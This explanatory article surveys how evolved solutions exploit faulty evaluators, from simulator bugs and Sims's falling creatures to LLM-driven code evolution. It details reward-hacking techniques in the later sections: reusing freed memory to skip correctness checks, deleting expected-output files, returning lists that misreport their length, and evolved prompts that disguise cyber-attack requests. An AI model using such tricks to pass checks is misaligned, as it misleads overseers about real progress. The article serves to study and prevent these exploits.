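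Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem when they evolved the shapes of soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator chose the length of its time steps based on an estimate of each robot's stability. It treated robots with many cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps. Robots with only a few cells got long steps, so their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then corrected the impossible position by pushing the robot upwards, which gave it energy it had not generated itself.

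The robots that Cheney's team evolved had very few cells and vibrated quickly across the ground. A robot's shape affected both how well it moved and how accurately the simulator tested it, and selection favoured shapes that were tested less accurately. In response, the team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the time step was calculated. Evolved programs have since exploited similar gaps between checks. For example, AlphaEvolve's programs used curves that dipped below zero between test points.

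Commercial software can have such faults too. In the video game NERO, released in 2005, players trained robots that evolved during play, and they could build walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in Torque, the software that ran the game's world. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

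### A perfect landing and impossible carbon

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping planes on an aircraft carrier. An incoming plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to slow the plane quickly without damaging it or injuring the pilot. The score therefore penalized large forces.

The simulator stored the force as a number with a maximum size, and counting past the maximum started again from zero, like a car's mileage counter. For example, if the maximum were 65,535, a force of 65,000 would score terribly, but a force of 65,536 would be recorded as zero. Controllers that braked hard enough to wreck a real plane sometimes got a calculated force of zero and a perfect score.

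Feldt became suspicious because the problem was hard and evolution had solved it almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he examined the simulator. The speed would make sense if some of the early random controllers already braked extremely hard. A search that started with gentle braking and changed it gradually would have scored worse and worse before it reached the overflow, but a random population needs only one controller that brakes hard enough to cause it.

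The experience led Feldt to propose using evolution deliberately to find bugs in software, and his papers were early works in the field now called search-based software engineering.

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to buckyballs (hollow carbon cages). The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and each arrangement was scored by the energy the model calculated. The evolved arrangements had very low energy because they put every atom at the same point.

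According to Lehman and colleagues, the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the model had allowed it. The physicists changed the model to prevent atoms from overlapping, but the next results also had very low energy and broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

A well-tested model can still fail in this way. Physicists have good reason to test a model on arrangements of atoms that might exist, but little reason to check what energy it assigns to atoms that occupy the same point. The evolutionary algorithm scored whatever arrangements its variation produced, whether or not they were plausible.

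### Q*bert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether a very simple evolution strategy could play Atari games. In each round, they played one game with each of 798 noisy copies of a network with 1.7 million weights, then used the older rule to combine the 50 copies that scored the most points in the game.

In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms while avoiding enemies. One of the evolved networks completed the first level and then began jumping around, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million before the researchers' time limit ended the game. The best published score had been about 24,000. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over repeatedly. Nobody has explained the fault, and the game's original developers had not known of it, although they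 had worked on a different version.

The network scored around a million points only in its best games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested it in 30 games, each starting with up to 30 random moments of inactivity. It scored low in 22 of them and averaged 263,242 overall. Two more training runs with the same settings produced networks that averaged only 16,673 and 5,137. The exploit therefore needed a particular sequence of moves, which one training run happened to find and the resulting network could not repeat reliably.

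Another network collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. Instead, it repeatedly waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died. Accounts differ on why this worked. According to the 2018 paper, the player loses a life each time, but killing the enemy earns enough points for a new one. If so, the network may have found a legal strategy without exploiting any fault in the game. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, later attributed it to a known bug in which the game fails to count the jump as a lost life.

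The training set-up helped in both cases. Many researchers end a training game at the first death, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues let it continue so that networks could learn strategies that cover several lives. The team found both behaviours by watching the trained networks play. They did not try to repair the game, and they presented the bug's discovery as one of the paper's results.

### A winning move that crashed the opponent

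In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate students wrote programs to play a version of tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, where five in a row wins. Most of the programs searched through possible moves. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately choosing a square extremely far away.

The network could do this because some of its outputs were exponential, which let it choose both nearby and distant squares. With such an output, an input of 20 gives a coordinate of about 485 million, and a square board that wide would have more than 10¹⁷ squares. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

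The fault was in the opponents, not in the rules or the referee. The exponential outputs were a sensible design choice and were not intended as a way to attack opponents. Selection favoured the distant move only because wins followed it. An opponent that stored only the occupied squares would have survived the move, which would then have wasted the network's first turn.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

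Computer chips also depart from the models that engineers use to design them. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, tested every candidate on a real chip rather than in simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, whose cells and connections a computer can reconfigure by changing bits in the chip's memory. Evolution controlled the 1,800 bits that configured a corner of 10 by 10 cells.

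The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every millisecond and every tenth of a millisecond, so the circuit had to measure intervals about 100,000 times as long as a cell's delay.

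Thompson played each circuit five bursts of each tone and added up the output voltage during each burst. The score depended on the difference between the totals for the two tones. Early on, evolution exploited the measuring equipment, which responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. A circuit that passed its input straight through therefore earned a small score, and evolution got stuck on such circuits. Thompson recalibrated the score so that they earned nothing.

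With a population of 50 and about five seconds for each test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steady for 1 kilohertz, still close to a copy for 10 |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kilohertz and mostly low for 10, with very odd waveforms |
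| 2,800 | Low for 1 kilohertz and high for 10, with brief glitches at 10 |
| 4,100 | Steady, correct output for both tones |

Engineers treat this kind of chip as a set of switches that are either on or off. The switches are made of transistors, which can also take values in between, but digital design rules prevent those values from mattering. Thompson imposed no such rules, and circuits from intermediate stages of evolution produced waveforms that he thought would look absurd to a digital designer.

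To find out which cells the final circuit needed, Thompson held the output of one cell after another at a constant value and checked whether performance dropped. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and several of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. Holding one of these constant severely damaged performance. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. The circuit's timing is still not fully understood, but it seems to rely on a subtle electrical property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, which is a small unintended ability to store charge.

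The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C that the chip had experienced during evolution. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the higher tone occasionally dropped to zero for a moment. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening, the output for the lower tone briefly jumped to 5 volts.

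Moving the same design to another part of the chip reduced its score by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The design also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature, but Thompson's measurements show that its performance declined more gradually as the temperature changed. The circuit's high score was accurate, because it did distinguish the tones on that chip. Thompson had tested it on one part of one chip in one room, so nothing selected against designs that depended on those conditions.

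He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages, so that a circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would score badly on the others. Thompson and Layzell (2000) addressed this problem in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*.

### The oscillator that was a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a stranger result from the same line of research. Paul Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Oscillators normally use capacitors to set their timing, but he supplied only ten transistors and a board of electronic switches that could connect them in many ways.

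Transistors rarely begin to oscillate by chance, and in preliminary tests a score that rewarded only oscillation gave evolution nothing to build on. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, and gave extra credit for a steady frequency near the target:

score = a + k × (f_min/f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here, a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings. The constant k sets how much frequency counts. The ratio f_min/f_max is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and falls as the frequency varies more. Below 60 hertz, Layzell rewarded a circuit only for the strength of its output, to avoid giving credit for picking up Britain's 50-hertz mains electricity.

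Ten of the 20 evolutionary runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but when the researchers examined them with an oscilloscope, which displays a voltage over time, they saw a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory rather than generating their own signal. One of the researchers had anticipated a different stray signal, but not this one. The 20 readings used to score each circuit covered only 2 milliseconds, too short a time for the radio signal to vary noticeably, so it passed for oscillation.

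A radio needs an aerial, and Layzell had not provided one. The circuits used the metal tracks on the printed circuit board as one, connected to an open switch, which let almost no current through. The circuits were so sensitive that moving a hand close to one raised its output voltage.

Other circuits depended on equipment that nobody considered part of the experiment. In earlier work, Layzell had found a circuit that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope measuring it, because a tiny current was flowing through the instrument to earth. A simulation of the circuit worked when it included the oscilloscope as a simple resistor, which confirmed the explanation. Some of the genuine oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Even with the iron unplugged, they would start again if the computer set all the switches afresh in the same order, but not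 if it used a different order.

Bird and Layzell were more interested in what the radio implied about simulation than in preventing it. They argue that a simulated circuit could not have become a radio unless a programmer had included radio waves in the simulation, whereas a physical circuit can use anything that affects it. Restricting the circuits would make them easier to understand, but it would also rule out unusual designs that might be useful. A longer measurement would probably have excluded this radio, but not a circuit that relied on the soldering iron.

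### Why selection finds the errors

A candidate's score is F + e, where F is the score a perfect evaluator would give it and e is the evaluator's error. The number of copies made of a candidate depends only on this total, so it can succeed through a high F or a high e.

The Price equation shows how much of the gain comes from each. Suppose a candidate's number of offspring rises in proportion to its score, and F and e vary independently. Selection then raises the average error along with the average true quality, and the error's share of the total gain is

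Var(e) / (Var(F) + Var(e))

where Var is the variance, or squared standard deviation. If F has a standard deviation of 10 and e has one of 1, errors account for about 1 per cent of the gain, and the evaluator is serving its purpose well. Suppose that selection continues until all the candidates are about as good as real physics allows, and the standard deviation of F has fallen to 1. Errors then account for half of the gain, although the evaluator is no less accurate than before. When the error is enormous from the start, as with Feldt's brake, an exploit can win almost immediately.

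A fault also differs from a lucky test result because offspring can inherit the behavior that exploits it. If a robot scores well because of a random disturbance, its offspring will probably not have the same luck. If a creature gains energy by twitching, its offspring can inherit the twitch and gain energy from the same fault. Selection can then improve the exploit over many generations, as it would a real skill. The possible gains may also be larger, because free energy from a fault isn't subject to the physical limits of real swimming.

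Ordinary checks can easily miss such a fault. Suppose a simulator correctly scores 999 of 1,000 designs, all below 100, but gives the other one 10,000 instead of 5. Someone who checks 50 designs at random has a 5 per cent chance of including the misscored one, whereas a search for the highest score will choose it as soon as it comes up. People had played Q*bert for decades without its developers hearing of the fault, because human players have little reason to try the sequence of jumps that triggers it.

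Errors that lower scores are much harder to notice than errors that raise them, because selection moves away from the designs they affect. In 1996, David Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target when a change to the simulator accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The researchers noticed only that evolution was taking five times as long as before. When they watched the arm, they saw it slowly turn its elbow away from the target and then whip it back, using the momentum to swing the whole robot round.

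## How have evolved solutions raised their score without doing the task?

Repairing a simulator doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. In most of the following cases, the evaluator worked as written, but a solution could score well without doing the intended task. Lehman and colleagues think this gap between what researchers mean to select and what they actually select is probably the most common source of surprises in digital evolution.

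### Falling instead of walking

When Karl Sims first tried to evolve walking, he scored each virtual creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movements, but selection produced tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

A creature scored on its average speed can raise its score by being tall and falling over. When a stiff tower falls flat, its centre moves sideways by half the tower's height. In a ten-second test, the centre of a 10-metre tower therefore moves 5 metres, an average of half a metre per second, and a tower twice as tall scores twice as high. Each small increase in height raises the score a little, whereas a leg may be useless until the creature can also swing it properly. To prevent this, Sims let each creature fall and settle before he began to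 measure its speed.

Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, selected for jumping. His first score was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground.

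Some creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times as high. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air. A one-metre pole that turns upside down raises its foot about a metre without jumping. Measuring the height of whichever body part is lowest at each moment would prevent this, because that height stays at zero until the whole creature has left the ground.

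### Requirements nobody wrote down

Sometimes the score measures a real part of the goal but leaves out something experts take for granted. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that was twice as good, by the formal criteria, as the designs another algorithm had found, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

Marc Schoenauer used evolutionary search to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. He scored each candidate structure with a standard criterion from geology, based on how the waves align. Some structures scored very well, but an expert saw chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that nobody experienced with such data would accept. Very different arrangements of rock can produce similar echoes, so a good match doesn't guarantee a realistic structure.

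A limit on thickness would fix the lens problem. It is much harder to write down everything that makes a rock formation plausible to a geologist, and such knowledge may be stated only after an absurd result shows what was left out.

### Patterns in the tests

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune studied how networks can learn new things without losing what they already know. They presented each evolving network with a series of objects, rewarding it for eating food and punishing it for eating poison. They randomly changed which objects were poisonous in each generation, so that a network could not inherit the answers and had to learn them during its lifetime.

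Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network didn't need to tell them apart. It could use the result of its last choice to decide the next one, and so eat every second item. This trick couldn't be seen from the high scores, and the researchers found it only by examining the networks. Randomizing the order solved the problem, because the rule would then be right only about half the time.

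The choice of tests can also limit what programs written by a language model do. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover an n by n grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. In the prompt, they asked for a method that works for every n, but their evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares, such as 36.

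AlphaEvolve found the best possible answer when the grid size n was a perfect square (45 tiles for n = 36), but its results for other sizes were inconsistent. No program had cheated. The prompt could influence which programs the language model wrote, but their survival depended only on the grid sizes the evaluator tried.

### When a missing answer counts as a success

GenProg repairs faulty software by genetic programming, scoring each candidate program by the number of tests it passes. In an evaluation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, it had to repair a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg altered the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

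A list is in order if no item is larger than the one after it. An empty list has no items that could break this rule, so it always passes. Several other wrong answers would pass too.

| Output when the input is 3, 1, 2 | In order? | Same numbers as the input? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Empty list | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | No |
| 3, 1, 2 | No | Yes |

A second test can check that the output contains each number as many times as the input does. Only the correct answer passes both tests. Checking the output's length instead would not be enough, because 1, 1, 1 has the right length. The two tests apply only to the lists that the evaluator tries. If it always uses the same few lists, a program could store the sorted versions, so generating new lists each time is safer.

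In other experiments with GenProg, the evaluator compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the files, and the evaluator gave a perfect score when it found nothing to compare.

The deletion raised the other programs' scores as well, leaving all the scores equal, so selection could no longer favor any of them, including the program responsible. Storing the files where programs can't change them would prevent this, as would treating a missing file as an error.

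Another project limited the processor time a program could use, to stop programs that ran too long. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers eventually got working repairs in all these cases by changing the score or forbidding certain actions.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a recent version of the same mistake in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. To test defences against misuse, they had AlphaEvolve improve a prompt that disguises requests for help with cyber attacks. In early runs, the evolved prompts sometimes produced requests so long that they crashed the servers running the language model, and the evaluator counted the missing reply as a successful attack. The team reduced the problem by counting missing replies as failed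 attacks.

### Answers that interfere with the scoring

AlphaEvolve can't edit the function that scores its programs, but that function has to handle whatever the programs return. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. One mathematician reported that the system had invented a new type of list and changed what its length meant.

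In Python, a candidate program can return a list that reports a false length. Suppose the task is to find as many points as possible that satisfy some condition, and the evaluator checks each point and then reads the list's length. A candidate could return ten valid points in a list that reports a length of 1,000. The evaluator would check each point correctly, but the final count would come from the candidate's own code. The evaluator can prevent this by copying the points into an ordinary list and counting them there.

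Evolving programs for speed has produced similar exploits. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built the AI CUDA Engineer to evolve kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reports the company's claim that some kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as the versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that the system had exploited a memory bug in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

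Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an updated benchmark for kernels written by language models, lists a memory exploit among the common ones. It can work as follows:

1. The evaluator runs a trusted program and stores the right answer in memory.
2. It releases that memory for other uses without erasing it.
3. The candidate asks for space for its own output and receives the same memory.
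4. The candidate does nothing, and the evaluator finds the right answer where the output should be.

Doing nothing takes almost no time, so the kernel seems both correct and extremely fast. The evaluator can expose the exploit by filling the memory with random numbers before the kernel runs.

In other exploits on the lab's list, candidates call an existing library function instead of doing the calculation in new code, or contain a genuine new kernel but never run it. Both can return correct answers, so a stricter check of the output would not catch them. The evaluator has to examine how the program obtained its answer.

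The lab also gives guidelines for judging whether a claimed speed makes sense. Hardware sets limits that no code can avoid. For example, a kernel that has to read 2 gigabytes from memory that delivers 2,000 gigabytes per second needs at least a millisecond. A measured time of a hundredth of a millisecond must then be wrong, even if nobody has found the fault yet.

### An impossible score and a talkative oracle

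A known limit also helps expose exploits in mathematics. In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve had to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The score was the smallest overlap for any shift of up to one unit, divided by the square of the area under the function. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411, but AlphaEvolve always eventually found a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score.

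These functions exploited the way the evaluator calculated areas. A computer often estimates an area from a function's height at selected points. If a function drops to zero at those points and equals 1 everywhere else, the estimate is zero, however large the real area is. The score formula divided by the square of the area, so an estimate ten times too small could make the score a hundred times too high. Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width, because a computer can calculate their areas without sample points.

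Evaluators that contain a language model have further weaknesses. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to identify hidden mathematical functions. A program gained 1,000 units for each correct guess. It lost 1 unit each time it looked up the function's value at a point, and 10 units each time it asked a simple question of an "oracle", a language model that knew the function. The game ended after five wrong guesses. The early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic.

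Testing one program on about a hundred functions took hundreds of questions, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model as the oracle. They had told it never to reveal the function, but some question wordings led it to do so, for instance by replying that it was easy to decide whether 1/(x + 6) was periodic. Selection then favoured the programs that got the oracle to reveal the function most quickly.

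The researchers responded by accepting only "yes" or "no" and treating any other reply as "yes". Each reply then carried at most one bit, so picking out one function from a million using replies alone would take about 20 questions, or 200 units, whereas a single slip had taken 10. This worked better, but the cheap model often gave wrong answers, especially to harder questions. The evolved programs still beat those without access to language models, though they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

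### Scores that rise by luck

A score can also improve without any exploit or real progress. Kramár and colleagues mainly used AlphaEvolve to design better probes for detecting requests for help with cyber attacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. The score combined missed attacks and false alarms. AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs, starting from an existing type of probe.

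The search closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting probe and the best performance the researchers thought possible. But the evolved probes improved less on the final tests than they had during the search. The researchers believe that a large early improvement came from chance, because training a probe begins with random numbers and some of them happen to lead to a better score.

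Choosing the best of many noisy scores favours lucky candidates, which can then become parents in place of better ones. Suppose 2,500 designs are equally good, and chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be about 3.5 points above the designs' true quality. Averaging four training runs per design halves the noise and reduces the overestimate to about 1.75 points, but takes four times as much training. Kramár and colleagues also used several runs per design to reduce noise.

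The final tests included some abilities that the search had not scored. The researchers had left out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful request past a model's safeguards. The table gives error rates in per cent for the starting probe and two evolved ones.

| Test | Starting probe | Early evolved probe | Late evolved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 87.9 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
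| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4 | 42.3 | 11.3 |
| Weighted error on all tests | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Both evolved probes were better overall, mostly because they caught attacks in long prompts, but they were much worse than the starting probe at catching known jailbreaks. The score did not penalize that loss. Similarly, nothing protected a language model's general knowledge when an evolution strategy trained it only on arithmetic puzzles. Many of the paper's results have wide error bars, so the smaller differences in the table may not mean much.

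### What hidden tests can catch

Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run and comparing the evolved programs' scores with their results on held-out measures, which are tests that play no part in selection. If the held-out results lag behind, the researchers look for the reason and fix the evaluator before starting a larger run.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses the same idea to study exploits systematically, across thousands of runs with three language models and five kinds of coding agent. The agents repeatedly revise code to improve a score that takes little compute to calculate, and the researchers then test the code on real tasks that the agents can't see. If that score rises while performance on the real tasks stays the same or falls, the apparent progress isn't genuine.

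A hidden test helps only if it changes something the exploit relies on. New lists of numbers would catch a sorting program that had stored the old answers, but not one that always returns an empty list, unless the test also checked that the numbers were still there. Similarly, a hidden test that used the same faulty integration method would give an irregular function the same impossible score. A separate test can also fail if candidates recognize it, as some digital organisms evolved to do.

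Researchers can also make a hidden test less reliable by reusing it. Each time they adjust the evaluator until the held-out results improve, information from those results enters the search. After enough rounds, the test is no longer independent of the search, even though no program has had access to it.

### Looking for loopholes before a run

Before each experiment in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a language model compared the mathematicians' set-up with exploits that the AlphaEvolve team had already seen. The mathematicians could also test the starting program and the scoring function on a small scale and look at pictures of the results. A full run may take thousands of calls to a language model over several days, so finding a fault beforehand saves a lot of computing.

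The paper describes the critique as effective at identifying common exploits, but new ones often appeared during the runs. One participant reported that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The critique relies on exploits that people have already described, whereas a run may try tens of thousands of programs against one particular evaluator. The researchers acknowledge that they have limited evidence of how well tools like this work.

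Participants often launched a short run, looked at what the best programs produced, changed the set-up and started again. They started runs of several days only after these revisions. This took patience and a lot of computing, and participants had no strict limits on cost or usage. Researchers with smaller budgets may not be able to restart as often.

Some scoring changes that help the search also create loopholes. One participant wanted to slice all the edges of a geometric figure with as few planes as possible. Scoring only complete solutions gives the search little guidance, so the participant and the AlphaEvolve team discussed partial credit. But slicing 99 per cent of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them.

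Suppose the score is the number of planes plus 10 times the share of edges missed, and lower is better. Six planes that slice every edge would score 6. Five planes that miss 1 per cent of the edges would score 5.1, so the incomplete answer wins. If the penalty is 1,000 times the share instead, the five planes score 15 and lose. The team suggested a fairly high penalty, which lets the search move through incomplete solutions but still ranks complete ones first.

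### Checking the winners, and the parents

Researchers can also use a forgiving score during the search and a strict test afterwards. When AlphaEvolve fitted 593 balls around a central one, the score measured how much the balls overlapped. Computers round most numbers, so the measured overlap may never reach exactly zero. But once it was below about 10⁻²⁰, the researchers could prove that a slight adjustment would remove it.

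For a problem about where a function last changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues tried a fast check with rounded numbers and a slower one with exact fractions. The fast check lets a program try more functions in its fixed time, but rounding can hide a small dip below zero. The exact check removes that loophole, but the program can try fewer functions.

An evaluator can also be built so that its approximation errors only lower scores, though it may then miss good solutions. The researchers used one for a three-dimensional version of the moving-sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get round the corners of a corridor. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of small movements, so they divided the object into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, slightly less than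 their estimate of 1.84.

The timing of a check matters because offspring can inherit exploits. FunSearch discards functions that produce invalid sets before they enter its database, so they never become parents. If researchers check only the final winner, an exploit may already have spread through the population. In a system such as AlphaEvolve, it can spread both through inherited code and through the language model's use of that code as an example of a successful program. Deleting the winner would then leave the exploit in other stored programs, so the researchers have to score those programs again with a repaired evaluator or restart the run.

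Strictly checking every candidate may be too slow, but checking only prospective parents can take much less time. Suppose scoring a candidate takes one second, a strict check takes ten, and 50 of 1,000 candidates are due to become parents. Scoring and checking all 1,000 takes 11,000 seconds, while scoring them all and checking only the 50 takes 1,500. The strict check also misses some exploits, though, and a candidate that uses one of them can still become a parent.

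## How common are such exploits, and do they need evolution at all?

Many of the older cases come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which cannot show how often exploits occur. Its organisers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing surprising happened, so the 90 surprises could have come from a thousand experiments or a million.

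Many of the 32 cases aren't exploits. One of the collection's four categories covers valid solutions that exceeded the researchers' expectations, and another covers results that resembled biology. In one of these cases, a simulated six-legged robot had to walk without putting its feet on the ground, so it turned over and walked on its elbows.

Published research probably has the opposite bias. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers usually treat such surprises as obstacles, fix the bug and leave the story out of their papers.

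The evidence for individual cases also varies. Thompson's circuit and the Q*bert network come from published experiments with detailed methods and measurements. Videos show Sims's creatures falling over and Krcah's creatures turning upside down, though a video of one creature can't show how many others did the same. The collection cites no paper or recording for the tic-tac-toe match or the impossible carbon, so readers have to rely on the memories of people who were there.

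The accounts are first-hand, since the contributors of the chosen anecdotes became co-authors, and the organisers say the collection was fact-checked. But its accounts of Thompson's circuit and Q*bert differ in places from the original papers. The collection is still good evidence that selection can exploit many kinds of flaw, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a given kind can be exploited.

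### Exploit rates in evolving code

Newer systems store every program they test, so researchers can count exploits. Oved, Pony and colleagues (*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, 2026) analysed 600 runs in which a language model evolved code. The runs covered five tasks and three search methods, with 40 runs for each combination and 200 rounds per run. They checked whether the best program in each run had done its job, and reran it when they couldn't tell from the logs.

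| Task | What the evaluator wrongly accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling 300 transactions | A schedule with only 3 of them | 3 of 120 |
| Planning a broadcast of data | A plan that sent nothing | 2 of 113 |
| The same | A plan that misreported its price | 2 of 113 |
| Running a language model for many users | Answering 2 per cent of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles into a square | Nothing | 0 of 120 |
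| The Heilbronn problem, placing points in a triangle | Nothing | 0 of 120 |

The rates range from zero to 18 per cent, although the language model and the three search methods were the same throughout, so much of the difference must come from the tasks and their evaluators. The evaluators for the two geometry problems checked the output themselves, and no winner exploited them.

Circle packing did produce exploits in another system. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, evolved programs with coding agents, which can read files, run tests and correct their own code before submitting it. The goal was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. When nobody screened the programs, the highest recorded score was over 10 billion, while the best valid scores are about 2.636.

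A second language model screened the programs and flagged an average of 16.6 per cent in one setting (about 570 programs per run) and 7.8 per cent in another (about 340 per run), with two runs in each setting. These rates cover all programs, so they aren't comparable with those in the table, which cover only the winner of each run.

When a smaller model wrote the programs, the screening model flagged none of the 90 to 100 in each run. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The smaller model also did the screening in every case, so it may have missed some exploits, but the top scores in its own runs were plausible even without screening. The conclusion rests on only two models and one puzzle, which is a larger weakness.

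### Better scores that do not carry over

A program can also overfit its tests without exploiting a fault in them. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues looked for this in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), using EvoTrace, their dataset of 121 runs by four evolutionary frameworks. The dataset contains more than 10,000 programs for 16 tasks, six mathematical and ten from programming contests.

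The contest problems have public tests, which guided the search, and private ones, which the contest uses for judging. For 30 combinations of framework and problem, the researchers compared the starting program with the final one on the private tests. The private result improved along with the public score in nine cases, got worse despite a better public score in another nine, and didn't change in the remaining twelve.

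Some of the losses were only a few points on the contest's rating scale, but three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. On one problem, the frameworks OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both raised their public scores, but on the private tests OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

Pelleriti and colleagues also used a language model to sort the edits into nine types, such as bug fixes, changes of algorithm and adjustments to numerical settings. Its labels exactly matched a human's for 74.5 per cent of a sample of 200 edits. Adjustments to numerical settings were the most common type. Edits that added or removed an outside software library were rare, but their odds of raising the score were 3.6 times as high as those of other edits.

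In a typical run, about 30 per cent of added lines restored lines that the same lineage had deleted, usually about five rounds earlier. In one run, a setting changed from 0.99992 to 0.99988, returned to 0.99992, disappeared and then came back. The paper's main text describes the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to an appendix, the figure also counts lines that returned with different numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. The share of exact repeats may therefore be lower.

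Much of the later progress on the mathematical tasks could have come from simple tuning. The researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and used a standard algorithm to adjust only their numerical settings, testing 24 versions of each, which improved 22 of the programs. They compared the tuned versions of 15 programs with the best program evolution had found by the end of the run, and 13 were at least as good. A rising score can therefore come from better settings for an early idea rather than from new ideas.

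### Evolution against independent attempts

If evolution's success comes mainly from trying many programs, asking a language model for many separate programs and keeping the best should be enough. Researchers often compare the two methods using equal numbers of programs, but an evolved program takes more compute to produce because its prompt includes the parent and other stored programs, while an independent attempt needs only the task description.

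Oved and colleagues found that each new program in an evolutionary run used about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write), compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent attempt. The same number of tokens therefore allows about six times as many independent attempts.

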